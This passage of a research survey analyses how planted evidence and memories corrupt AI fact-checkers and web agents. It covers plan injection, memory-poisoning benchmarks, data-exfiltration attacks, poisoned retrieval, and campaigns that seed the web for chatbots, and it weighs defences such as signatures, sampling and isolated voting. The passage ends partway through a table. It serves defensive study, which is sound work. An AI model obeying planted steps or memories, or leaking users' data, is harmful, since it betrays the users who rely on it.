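Some agents also store a plan of the steps they intend to take. In *Context manipulation attacks* (June 2025), Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker adds steps to this plan, which they call plan injection. The added steps are meant to look like steps the agent could have planned itself. The attacker can write to the stored context but can't change the user's request, the web pages or the agent's code. An attacker could get this access if the agent keeps its context unprotected on the user's computer or with another company, or if someone compromises a browser extension.

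They tested Agent-E, a web agent whose separate planner ran on GPT-4o. There were 15 tasks of each type, and the agent attempted each task five times. In the factual tasks, the attacker wanted a wrong answer, for example that the United States has the largest population of any country. Crude insertions never worked, while steps written to fit the task worked 18.7% of the time. On questions of opinion, such as which technology product has been most influential, crude insertions worked 70.7% of the time and steps written to fit the task worked 94.7% of the time.

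The low rate on factual tasks is somewhat reassuring for fact-checking, but the model could probably answer a question about population from its training alone, and ADMIT's planted passages worked far better on claims that the model couldn't settle that way. An attacker might also prefer to leave the answer alone and remove a step, such as the reverse image search, whereas Patlan and colleagues only added steps.

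On 45 other web tasks, an attacker used either plan injection or prompt injection to try to make the agent send out the user's private data. Without defences, both attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. Two defences, marking web content as data and adding safety rules to the agent's instructions, made prompt injection much less successful. But a single corrupted plan still succeeded 46% of the time on Agent-E, and a similar attack on the memory of Browser-use, an agent without a separate planner, succeeded 63% of the time.

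Plan injection requires access to the agent's storage, so it isn't necessarily the greater danger. But a defence that treats only web content as suspect won't protect the agent's own notes.

### From storage to harm and repair: MemSecBench

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tracks planted memories from being saved to being used or removed. In one of its 310 cases, an attacker gets a household agent to save a rule that it may share device, lock and camera information with an after-sales team without asking. The agent is later given a different task, writing a maintenance summary, and the test records whether it sends the information. In a separate branch, the agent has to find and remove the bad memory without losing useful ones.

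The researchers ran every case on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. The table gives the average rates.

| Stage | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes to memory | 91.1% | All cases |
| The planted content stays there | 84.2% | All cases |
| A later task recalls it | 76.1% | All cases |
| The agent acts on it | 53.7% | All cases |
| The whole attack succeeds, including the harmful result | 50.3% | All cases |
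| Repair removes the planted content | 86.3% | Successfully poisoned cases |
| Repair keeps the useful memories | 62.5% | Successfully poisoned cases |
| Repair does both | 56.1% | Successfully poisoned cases |

Few of the attacks failed at storage or recall. The largest drop came when the agent decided whether to use the memories it had recalled, but it still acted on about seven in ten of them.

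Repair rates depended heavily on the combination of memory system, agent software and language model. The memory system A-MEM had both the best rate, 93.3%, and the worst, 21.2%, in different combinations. An operator therefore can't judge a memory system's safety apart from the agent that uses it. Small differences mean little, because each case ran only once per combination and the language model that judged most stages agreed with two human annotators on about 91% of a sample.

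Many of the planted memories in these cases were rules about what the agent may do, whereas a fact-checker would more often save a false statement about the world. The content came from external sources, the usual route into a fact-checker, in only 54 of the 310 cases. Repair could also be harder for a fact-checker because it usually has no file that lists the right answers, while the agents could compare their memories with trusted files in the workspace.

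### False statements and provenance labels

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested memories that were simply false, such as a statement that the user has 15 playlists when the real number is 20. For each of 120 questions about past conversations, a language model wrote three false exchanges in a single attempt. These 360 entries made up about 1.2% of the memory but reduced answer accuracy from 85.0% to 30.0%.

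A filter that checked every entry before saving it caught none of the 360 malicious entries. The same filter caught 83.2% of planted instructions in another test, but these entries contained false information rather than instructions.

Karunanidhi, whose company makes the memory software in these tests, also examined provenance labels, which record the route by which an entry arrived. The user's own conversations count as internal, while web pages and tool results count as untrusted. When the system searches its memory, it ranks entries mainly by

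score = a × similarity to the question + b × trust

where trust is 0.7 for internal entries and 0 for untrusted ones. An untrusted entry outranks an internal one only if its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × b/a. With the software's default weights, a = 0.60 and b = 0.15, that margin is 0.175. The false entries reused the wording of the questions and were about 0.32 more similar than the true ones, so they easily cleared it. Raising b to 0.35 and lowering a to 0.45 increased the margin to 0.544.

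| Contents of the memory | Labels off | Default weights | Stronger weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| True internal entries, false untrusted entries | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| The same, with many harmless untrusted entries | 31.7% | not tested | 70.0% |
| True evidence labelled untrusted, no attack | 85.8% | not tested | 4.2% |

The default weights made no significant difference. The stronger weights helped against the attack by shutting out almost everything labeled untrusted. But when the true evidence carried that label, the system never found it, and accuracy fell to 4.2%.

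The last row matters most for fact-checking because nearly all of a fact-checker's evidence comes from the web. If every page has the same label, the label can't separate good pages from bad ones. If the system's own notes count as internal, they will outrank new evidence, including evidence that would correct them. A useful label would have to identify the publisher and stay attached when the base model summarises the page. Otherwise, a false statement could count as internal merely because the system had rewritten it.

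Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the recalled entries may be untrusted, instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't tested this.

### Signed memories and random samples: SMSR

Sharma (2026) proposes a two-part defence in *SMSR*. The first part adds a cryptographic signature to every memory that arrives through the agent's normal process, and the system ignores unsigned entries. The signature depends on a secret key, so somebody who breaks into the database can't produce a valid one. In tests, this reduced the success rate of such attacks from at least 93% to zero.

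A signature shows how an entry got into memory, not whether it is true. If the agent reads a false page and saves a note about it, the note gets a valid signature. The second part of SMSR deals with this case:

1. The system recalls the 20 signed memories most similar to the question.
2. It draws five of them at random and answers the question from those five.
3. It does this five times, each time with a new draw from all 20.
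4. A language model classifies each answer, and the most common class wins. (Sharma found that counting answers by their exact wording gave the attacker an advantage.)

With one planted memory among the 20, a draw of five leaves it out 75% of the time and includes it 25% of the time. The attacker needs it in at least three of the five draws. The probability of that is

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%

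SMSR's certificate is an upper limit on how often the attack can succeed. It assumes that every answer based on a draw with the planted memory will be wrong, so a more persuasive text can't raise the limit. It also assumes that the other draws don't produce the attacker's answer, that the classification is right and that ties don't go to the attacker. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time.

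The limit rises quickly when the attacker plants more memories.

| Planted memories among those recalled | Limit with 20 recalled | Number to recall for a limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 68.4% | 57 |

Sharma argues that companies can keep the number low by restricting how much each user can write and rejecting near-copies. Both measures are harder to apply in a fact-checker that saves notes from the open web, where one attacker can publish many differently worded pages.

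Another test came closer to that situation because the agent saved the false information itself after talking to the attacker. The attack succeeded 65.3% of the time without a defence and 5.3% of the time with SMSR. A-MemGuard, which compares answers given with and without memory, did about as well as SMSR in a separate comparison (3.8% against 8.0%), but it has no certificate. All these tests used 15 invented scenarios about company policy.

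SMSR needs ten model calls per question where an ordinary agent needs one, although running them in parallel keeps the response time to about twice the usual. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%. Sharma also recommends changing the secret key every 30 to 90 days, which invalidates all earlier memories, so a fact-checker would regularly lose its stored evidence.

Random draws also create a problem when checking a claim depends on a single true memory. If the fact that a satirical site published the Connery letter is in just one of 20 saved notes, that note also appears in at least three of the five draws only 10.4% of the time. SMSR limits how often the attacker's answer wins, but it doesn't guarantee the correct answer.

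### Expiry dates and re-checking

Chen and colleagues give an example of an error that an expiry date could prevent. A document describes a temporary payment procedure, valid until 30 June. The agent saves the procedure without the date and follows it in July, sending money to an obsolete account. A fact-checker could attach an expiry date to each finding and search again after that date. Findings about election counts or ongoing floods would need to expire within hours, while the publication date of an old letter could stay for years.

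Expiry dates limit how long an error lasts, but an attacker could still benefit from it during the most important days of a news story. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) includes a fallback method for replacing old facts with newer ones. A language model compares a new fact with similar stored ones, and if they conflict, the new fact becomes the current one. This suits facts that really change, but a recent false statement could displace an older true one.

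The system could also re-check some cached verdicts when it reuses them. Suppose it re-checks a random 10% of reuses, and a fresh check catches an error 70% of the time. Each reuse then has a 7% chance of exposing a wrong verdict, and the verdict has about a 23% chance (0.93²⁰) of surviving 20 reuses. Popular claims would be corrected sooner because people ask about them more often. The fresh check has to run without the old notes and verdicts, or it could repeat the mistake. If the check finds an error, the operator needs to know which other entries relied on the same page, so each saved finding should list its sources.

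None of these studies tested expiry dates or random re-checking on a fact-checker. Provenance labels, signatures and random draws have at least been tested against planted memories in other agents. A first experiment with MERMAID could plant one false document, let the system check a claim with it, remove the document, and count the errors on later claims about the same subject.

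## Combining partial findings into a verdict

A fact-checking system has to combine its findings on each sub-claim into one verdict. The method it uses determines how many findings an attacker has to change to alter the verdict, and how often ordinary errors make the verdict wrong.

Take an invented claim: "In 2023, Mayor Jones closed the town library and sold the building to her brother for half its value." It has five parts: Jones was mayor in 2023, she closed the library, she sold the building, the buyer was her brother, and he paid half its value. Suppose the first three are true and the last two are false.

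If every part must hold, the system refutes the claim. A majority vote supports it, three to two, although the accusation is false. A weighted vote refutes it, four to three, if the two false parts, the brother and the price, count double. A model that reads all the findings and decides would probably also refute the claim, because selling a building isn't a scandal without the brother and the low price.

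InFact and DEFAME both leave the verdict to a language model instead of a fixed formula. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts InFact among the systems that give one model the claim and the evidence and ask for a verdict. DEFAME's base model summarises the key findings from the running report and picks a label. Using a model helps when one finding explains the others, as with the satirical origin of the Connery letter. DEFAME resisted PoisonedRAG more than half the time even when the attack's documents filled most of its search results, whereas a simple majority vote over those results would usually have produced the attacker's verdict.

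A model can also weigh findings badly when nobody has planted evidence. HerO, another system that leaves the verdict to one model, rejected the claim that 52% of Nigeria's current population lives in urban areas. It relied on a figure of 36% from 2008, although it had also retrieved a more recent source that gave 52%.

### Five sub-claims under attack

Suppose an attacker can flip the finding on any sub-claim with probability 0.4, independently of the others. This number is illustrative, since the Fact2Fiction experiments measured success on whole claims.

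If all five parts of a claim are true and all must hold, one flipped finding is enough to discredit it. It survives with probability 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.92. Under majority vote, the attacker has to flip at least three findings, which has a probability of

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

To get a false claim supported, the attacker targets only its false parts. The claim about the mayor has two, and under the all-must-hold rule both flips must succeed, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.4², or 0.16.

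| False parts out of five | Attacker's chosen verdict | Success if all must hold | Success under majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuted | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 1 | Supported | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Supported | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Supported | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 5 | Supported | 0.01 | 0.32 |

The two values of 1.00 occur without any attack, because the true parts already have a majority. Someone who writes a false claim can get the same result by padding it with true details. Majority vote is therefore a poor rule for combining sub-claims, even though it looks much safer in the first row.

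Requiring every part of a claim to hold makes it hard to get a false claim endorsed but easy to get a true one rejected. A system can reduce this problem by using more than two labels, so that it can return "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence" instead of "refuted" when the evidence on one part is missing or contradictory. A true claim still doesn't get a "supported" verdict in such cases, but the system no longer labels it false.

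Weighting the questions keeps a false part of a claim from being outvoted, but it gives attackers an obvious target. If the question about the brother has a weight of 5 and the other four have a weight of 1 each, that question alone decides the verdict. An attacker who can flip its answer with probability 0.4 then flips the verdict with the same probability, whether from true to false or from false to true. Fact2Fiction's budget planning targets such questions.

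When a model reads all the findings and decides the verdict, there is no fixed number of findings an attacker must change to flip it. One persuasive finding might be enough, or four might fail, so the model's resistance can't be calculated in advance and has to be measured by testing.

### How ordinary errors accumulate

If five checks are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, all five are correct only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Under the all-must-hold rule, a system would therefore wrongly reject 41% of true five-part claims even without an attacker. Each check would have to be about 97.9% accurate for all five to be right 90% of the time. If the same claim were split into ten parts, ten checks at 90% accuracy would all be correct only 35% of the time.

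Majority vote is much less sensitive to individual errors. If all five parts are true, it gives the wrong verdict less than 1% of the time. But this is because it ignores up to two negative findings, including correct ones.

Errors can also accumulate when the system needs the answer to one question before it can ask the next. Lo, Shalin and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning*, tested their system, CARP, on HOVER, a dataset of claims that need evidence from two to four Wikipedia articles. Using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CARP had an F1 score, averaged over the two labels, of 74.9 on claims that needed two articles and 65.4 on those that needed four. When CARP was given the right evidence instead of searching for it, the score fell only from 78.3 to 73.3. Searching therefore seems to account for nearly half of the decline, and reasoning for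 the rest.

### Checks that share a source

The calculations so far assume independent checks, but checks on parts of the same claim often use the same page. In the example about the mayor, a fake property record could give both the brother's name and the low price. The attacker then has to get one document accepted instead of two.

If one page determines every attacked finding and the system accepts it with probability 0.4, the results change as follows.

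| Attack on a claim with five parts | Independent checks | One shared page |
|---|---|---|
| Discredit a true claim, all must hold | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Discredit a true claim, majority vote | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Get a claim with two false parts supported, all must hold | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Under the all-must-hold rule, sharing a source makes it harder to discredit a true claim, because the attacker has one chance instead of five. But it also removes most of the rule's protection against endorsing a false claim. Real systems will usually fall between the two columns.

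Ordinary errors follow the same pattern. If five checks at 90% accuracy always succeed or fail together, all five are right 90% of the time, compared with 59% if they were independent. But a majority vote on a true claim is wrong 10% of the time instead of less than 1%, so the extra checks add no protection.

Efficient designs tend to increase this overlap. CARP's planner looks for sub-claims that it can check with the same sources, to avoid repeated retrieval. DEFAME's running report also makes its checks depend on each other. Using different language models makes their reasoning errors less alike, but it doesn't help much if they all read the same fake property record. A system could record which pages each finding relies on and count findings from a single page as one piece of evidence.

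### Counting wordings or counting verdicts

Even a simple vote can go wrong if the system counts the answers badly. Sharma found this when testing SMSR, the memory defence that answers a question five times from random samples of an agent's memories and takes a vote.

Suppose the question is when somebody took a photograph. Two samples contain a planted memory, and the model answers "It was taken this week" for both. The other three samples contain no date, and the model answers "I can't tell from these notes", "The notes give no date" and "There isn't enough information". These three answers mean the same thing, but a program that counts identical strings gives them one vote each, so the false answer wins with two.

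An attacker can win with a minority of the samples because a planted memory usually contains one specific claim, which the model tends to repeat in the same words, while there are many ways to say "I don't know". If no honest wording has more than a 1 in 32 chance of appearing, the chance that any two of three honest answers match is at most 3/32, or about 9%.

In one run of 15 scenarios with one planted memory each, counting identical strings gave an attack success rate of 93.3%. Counting verdicts instead gave 13.3%, although both methods used exactly the same answers. But 15 scenarios are very few, and over 30 repetitions of each, the success rate with verdict counting was 37.8%. Sharma didn't repeat the string count at that scale. Counting verdicts clearly helped, but the drop to 13.3% makes it look better than it is. (The 37.8% is also higher than SMSR's 8.0% in the larger memory test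 because there were only ten honest memories here, so random samples contained the planted one more often.)

A live system would also have to count verdicts differently. Sharma's judge, a language model, sorted answers into "correct", "malicious" and "neither", but a live system doesn't know in advance which answer is malicious, so it would have to group answers that mean the same thing. Fact-checking pipelines can avoid this problem at the final step because their verdicts come from a short list of labels. They are more likely to face it at earlier steps, if they vote on free-text answers to questions such as "Who first published this letter?"

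### Isolating passages before combining them

When a model reads ten passages together, one planted passage can affect how it interprets the other nine. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, propose a defence called RobustRAG, which separates the passages first:

1. The system divides the retrieved passages into groups, with one passage per group by default.
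2. The model answers the question from each group separately.
3. The system combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of each group.

When each group of passages produces its own answer, a planted passage can corrupt only its group's answer. For multiple-choice questions, the last step is a majority vote. If the leading answer among the clean passages is ahead by more votes than there are planted passages, the attacker can't change the result.

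Suppose the system reads ten passages and one is planted. If six of the nine clean passages lead to "refuted", two to "supported" and one to "not enough evidence", the planted passage can only reduce the lead from four votes to three. The verdict is therefore guaranteed to stay "refuted" whatever the planted passage contains, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. If the clean votes are split five to four, the planted passage can force a tie, so there is no guarantee.

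Open questions are harder because the answers vary in wording, as they did in SMSR. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages. In the tests on short answers, a keyword had to appear in at least 20% of the answers other than "I don't know", or in three answers if that was fewer. With ten such answers, the minimum is two, so a false name from one planted passage is discarded unless a clean answer also contains it. If only five passages produce an answer, the minimum is one and the false name is kept.

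The table shows results for Mistral-7B with ten passages. "Guaranteed accuracy" is the share of questions whose answers are certain to stay correct no matter what one planted passage contains.

| Questions | Accuracy without an attack | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 81% | 71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 71% | 38% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 61% | 26% |

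RobustRAG did better against actual attacks than it guarantees. On short-answer questions from RealtimeQA, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 80% against an ordinary system to 15%, and raised accuracy under attack from 16% to 72%. The defence took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system. It needs more model calls, but each call processes much less text.

These results are encouraging if the attacker can publish only one page, but the guarantee disappeared when five of the ten passages were planted. Fact2Fiction filled more than half of DEFAME's search results even at a poisoning rate of 1%, so RobustRAG couldn't have offered any guarantee there. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that useful clean passages have to outnumber planted ones, and say that defences should also reduce how many planted passages the search returns.

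Isolation can also fail when nearly all the passages were written in good faith. If one passage traces the Connery letter to Scoopertino and the other nine reproduce it as genuine, the correct answer loses the vote nine to one. A model that reads all ten together might notice that the first passage identifies the source of the letter in the other nine. This may partly explain why voting on separate passages helped ADMIT.

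RobustRAG's tests used models from 2023 and questions that a single passage can answer. For questions that need several passages, Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting them and applying the defence to each part. That would suit a fact-checker, but the chance that every part is guaranteed would fall as the number of parts grows. If each of five parts independently has a 71% chance of being guaranteed, all five are guaranteed only about 18% of the time (0.71⁵).

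The later *PRA-RAG* (2026) also combines separate groups. It draws several sets of three texts from the eight it retrieves and combines their embeddings before the model answers. By default, the attacker plants only one of the eight texts, so these experiments also involve an attacker with little control over the search results.

### CARP: two teams and a moderator

CARP has several agents debate the findings before reaching a verdict. After splitting the claim and retrieving evidence, it creates one team to support the claim and another to refute it. Each team uses two different language models, because copies of one model may share the same biases. The agents first write their statements independently. They then read the opposing team's statements and may revise their positions, but must explain why. Finally, a language model acting as moderator reads the whole debate and gives the verdict.

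Under the rule set by CARP's planner, a claim counts as supported only if every sub-claim does. CARP has only two labels, and it labels a claim as refuted if it lacks conclusive support. An attacker might therefore be able to discredit a true claim by making the evidence on one sub-claim unclear, without offering evidence against any of them. Lo and colleagues didn't test this, and the moderator might not follow the rule, since it is a model reading a debate and not a program that counts results.

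The adversarial debate about the findings helped a little. With the smaller models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, removing it lowered the F1 score by 1.5 to 2.7 points on HOVER and 3.2 points on FEVEROUS. Resolving unclear references in the sub-claims mattered more on the HOVER claims that needed four articles, where removing that step lowered F1 by 5.2 points, about twice as much as removing the debate.

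The benefit of mixing models is less certain. When CARP had to search for evidence, GPT-4o and Claude together scored about one point higher than GPT-4o alone. For HOVER claims that needed three articles, using both models took about 46 model calls per claim instead of 29. Lo and colleagues report results from single runs without error bars, so the one-point difference may be due to chance.

### Debating the same evidence

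*Debating Truth* describes a simpler design, DebateCV, and compares it to the meetings in which PolitiFact's journalists challenge each other's assessments. One debater argues that the claim is true and the other that it is false, using the same evidence. After each round, a moderator summarises the arguments and either continues the debate or, if nothing new has come up, gives a verdict.

One example claim was that the Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett as a Supreme Court justice on 26 October 2020. A single model found some sources that mentioned 27 October and answered "conflicting evidence". In the debate, one side argued that "confirmed" could mean the day she took office, which was the 27th. This exposed the ambiguity, and the moderator then saw that the date referred to the confirmation itself and judged the claim supported.

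The table shows accuracy on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims with retrieved evidence.

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 52.2% | 45.6% |
| Majority vote of three agents | 54.4% | 40.2% |
| Two cooperating agents | 57.0% | 45.4% |
| Debate, untrained moderator | 57.4% | 53.4% |
| One model, trained on the task | not tested | 70.2% |
| Debate, trained moderator | not tested | 72.0% |

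Voting slightly helped GPT-4o but hurt Llama. This can happen when each voter is wrong more often than right, because a vote may then reinforce their shared errors. With GPT-4o, debate did only slightly better than cooperation. Debate helped Llama more, but the debaters were always GPT-4o-mini, so the Llama moderator received arguments from another model. Most of the improvement in the last row came from training.

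The baselines in these comparisons are also weaker than they look. InFact reached 72.4% on the same development claims with GPT-4o, about 20 points more than the single GPT-4o model in the table. A well-designed system without a debate can therefore match the trained version of DebateCV.

The untrained Llama moderator often avoided a clear verdict. It chose "conflicting evidence" for 26.2% of claims that had a different correct label, compared with 12.6% for a single Llama model. He et al. suggest that the moderator may have tried to agree with both debaters. Training reduced this error rate to 1.5%.

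An attacker could exploit this weakness by planting a document that backs a false claim. One debater always has to support the claim, so it will argue for the planted document. If the other debater can't find good evidence against it, an indecisive moderator may answer "conflicting evidence". This is an inference from DebateCV's design, since its tests included irrelevant evidence but no planted documents.

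### When one agent misleads another

In their survey, Wei and colleagues warn that multi-agent systems may pass errors from one step to the next. This is plausible, since agents read each other's messages much as they read web pages. A false statement may gain credibility when another agent repeats it without naming the source. But the survey does not measure this in fact-checkers, and neither CARP nor DebateCV was tested with one deliberately misled agent.

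The closest evidence comes from CARP's tests without retrieved documents, where its agents relied only on their training. On claims that needed two articles, GPT-4o alone scored 71.7 and Claude alone 68.1, while the two together scored 68.9, close to the weaker model. Llama and Qwen showed the same pattern. Lo and colleagues found that the moderator seemed to choose "refuted" when the models disagreed and nothing could settle the matter. One dissenting agent might therefore get a true claim rejected, although these results don't show whether it would change the other agents' answers.

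If agents read each other's messages before voting, an attacker can change the verdict by misleading only one agent directly. As a rough calculation, suppose five agents vote and a planted document has misled one of them. If they vote before reading each other's messages, the misled agent loses four to one. If they read the messages first, and the misled agent's message persuades each of the other four independently with probability 0.3, it persuades at least two of them, enough for a majority, about 35% of the time.

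CARP's agents already write independent statements before reading the opposing side's, so an operator could save those first judgements and compare them with the final ones. If several agents changed their minds after reading the same message, the system could look up that message's source before accepting the new verdict. An experiment could make the same comparison after giving only one agent a false document, and count how many of the others change their verdicts.

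## Attempts to mislead live AI search and fact-checking services

Researchers disagree about whether an outsider could realistically plant evidence that a live fact-checking system would use. He et al. think this is realistic because fact-checkers collect evidence from the open web, and earlier studies showed that attackers can post false material on sites such as Wikipedia. They name two bots on X, @Grok and @AskPerplexity, as services that already give anyone a verdict and a justification. Ou et al. doubt that attackers have this much control, because they think attacks on evidence typically require tampering with a document collection or a search index, which is hard when a system searches the live web.

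An outsider can't edit Google's index, but can publish a page that Google then adds to it. The search may not rank that page high enough, however, and the model may not treat its claims as true. Journalists and researchers have tested this on live services, mostly chatbots that search the web. These chatbots may not follow the steps of a fact-checking pipeline, so their failures are only indirect evidence about multi-step fact-checkers.

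### An invented hot-dog contest

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried to mislead chatbots with a single post on his personal website, called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. The rest of the list mixed invented reporters with real ones who had agreed to appear. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were presenting the post's contents as fact within 24 hours.

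A man spent 20 minutes writing a web post that falsely claimed he was a hot dog eating champion, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) repeated the claim, while Anthropic's Claude did not. The answers almost certainly came from live search, because companies don't retrain their models on new web pages within a day.

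The topic had almost no competing sources, because the contest never happened and so couldn't have any honest coverage. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data on search interest in the topic is a flat line, though this measures how often people look something up, not how many pages exist. ADMIT's planted passages were also most successful when they had no real evidence to compete with.

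The question also helped Germain, because anyone who asks which technology journalist eats the most hot dogs assumes that such a ranking exists. A fact-checker would instead receive the claim that Germain won a contest in South Dakota, and could check who organised it or whether a local newspaper reported it. Since there were no other pages to find, the right verdict would be "not enough evidence".

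Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later tried to take Germain's title by publishing an article that ranked herself first, but the chatbot still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because several pages now repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which explained that it was false. If he is right, debunking a false claim can reinforce it if the model picks up the claim but not the correction. This is one anecdote from a light-hearted interview, and Germain couldn't remember whether the chatbot was Google's or ChatGPT. It suggests that a planted page is less likely to change a chatbot's answer once other pages cover the subject, even if those pages are wrong.

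Some companies already use the method for profit. Germain found health answers that drew on a fake study a company had put online. He also mentions an unnamed study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited a blog post by a company that had ranked itself first. That figure reflects how easily interested parties get retrieved, but not how often they deceive anyone, because a self-serving ranking isn't necessarily false.

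### Google's change of policy

On 15 May 2026, Google changed the opening of its spam policies. Google now defines spam as techniques used to deceive users or manipulate its search systems, including "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results.

eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* connects the change with the BBC's investigation, but Google maintains that it only clarified rules it already enforced. PPC Land also reports that the update adds no new rules. It makes explicit that the existing ones, on hidden text or mass-produced pages for example, apply to AI answers too.

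These rules are easier to apply to some attacks than to others. A program can detect white text on a white background, or hundreds of sites that copy the same articles. Germain's page was an ordinary blog post, and a reviewer could have recognised it as manipulation only by finding out that the contest was invented. Google would in effect need a reliable fact-checker to protect the search results that fact-checkers depend on. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) discusses a Cornell Tech paper on the difficulty of enforcing the policy at the source.

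The policy also covers only Google Search. It could help a system such as DEFAME when it searches Google, but a fact-checker that uses another search engine depends on that engine's rules.

### The Pravda network and NewsGuard's audits

A network of websites known as Pravda or Portal Kombat publishes on a far larger scale than Germain did. It has about 150 sites, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), which reports findings by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Vinci's *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation* cites NewsGuard's count of 3.6 million stories in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day.

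The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. People call this tactic "LLM grooming". The planted pages could influence a model through its training data or through search results retrieved when a user asks a question. Only the second route is evidence poisoning in the sense used here. Auditors who see only the chatbot's answer can't always tell which route was involved.

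In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the Pravda network had spread, according to Lawfare. It posed each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claims about a third of the time. In NewsGuard's wider audits, which aren't limited to this network, the rate of false information from leading chatbots rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, according to the Odessa Journal.

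These audits show that chatbots repeat the network's claims, but not that the network caused them to. Since the sites copy stories from elsewhere, a chatbot could have picked up the same story from Russian state media or a social media post. The leading and malicious prompts also make chatbots repeat the claims more often than ordinary questions would. But a fact-checker often receives something like a leading question, because the claim it has to check is stated as fact.

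### When better sources are missing

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) found much lower rates. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, submitting each prompt to each chatbot four times, on four computers. They found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. If they submitted the full set in both cities, those percentages are about 21 and 33 of 416 answers.

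The few references to Pravda sites came almost entirely from narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered and that closely matched Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", a term Maristany de las Casas (2025) uses in *Talking points* for subjects on which searches return few results from legitimate sources. On this reading, the chatbot uses the Pravda page because it finds little else, and the remedy is more coverage from reliable sources.

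An informal retest by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) had a similar result. ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the false stories from NewsGuard's prompts and linked to fact-checks. One story claimed that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and the other that Ukraine had banned his social network. The chatbots had good sources about these stories, so the retest doesn't show how they handle a false story before anyone has published a correction.

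The two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict. Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, notes that NewsGuard hasn't fully disclosed its method, while the academics published theirs in detail. If NewsGuard picked more claims that only fringe sites had covered, that alone would raise its rate. The academic study is easier to check, but 13 prompts is a small sample, and prompts about other stories could have given a different rate. Its *Model comparison appendix* (2025) covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Grok-2 and Grok-3, all of which newer models have since replaced.

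Information gaps and manipulation can go together, although the academic paper's full title attributes the references to "information gaps, not manipulation". An invented story, such as Germain's contest, starts out in a gap because honest reporters have no reason to write about an event that didn't happen until the story spreads. Alyukov and colleagues themselves accept that somebody may create a data void deliberately. One way would be to make up a distinctive name for a person, document or event, so that anyone who searches for the name finds only pages that repeat the story.

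Data voids could be a bigger problem for multi-step fact-checkers than for ordinary chatbots, because fact-checkers routinely write narrow questions. Many reliable pages may cover a politician's career while none covers the supposed sale of a house to her brother. A broad search would return the reliable pages, but a search about the sale might return only the attacker's. But another of the system's questions may turn up a page that debunks the story. None of the studies of live chatbots measured which effect is larger.

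A newer campaign also relied on volume. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* relays an August 2026 Guardian report about an Israeli-funded organisation that posed as an American think tank. Its website published about a hundred unsigned reports in nine days, totalling more than half a million words, apparently to make chatbots argue in Israel's favour. Of these reports, 73 appeared within two days. The article does not measure whether chatbots' answers changed.

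### Full Fact's test before and after its articles

If missing sources are the main problem, publishing a fact-check should help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, provides some evidence on this. It asked ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after publishing its own articles about them.

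Full Fact lists 39 major errors, 33 from before its articles appeared and six from afterwards. Some entries cover several models. Before the articles, for example, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash all accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok took a video of Spanish football fans for a protest in Albania, the same kind of error as in the Lyon photograph example. These are the six later errors:

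| Subject | Model | Error after the article |
|---|---|---|
| Fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission | Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro | Called it real |
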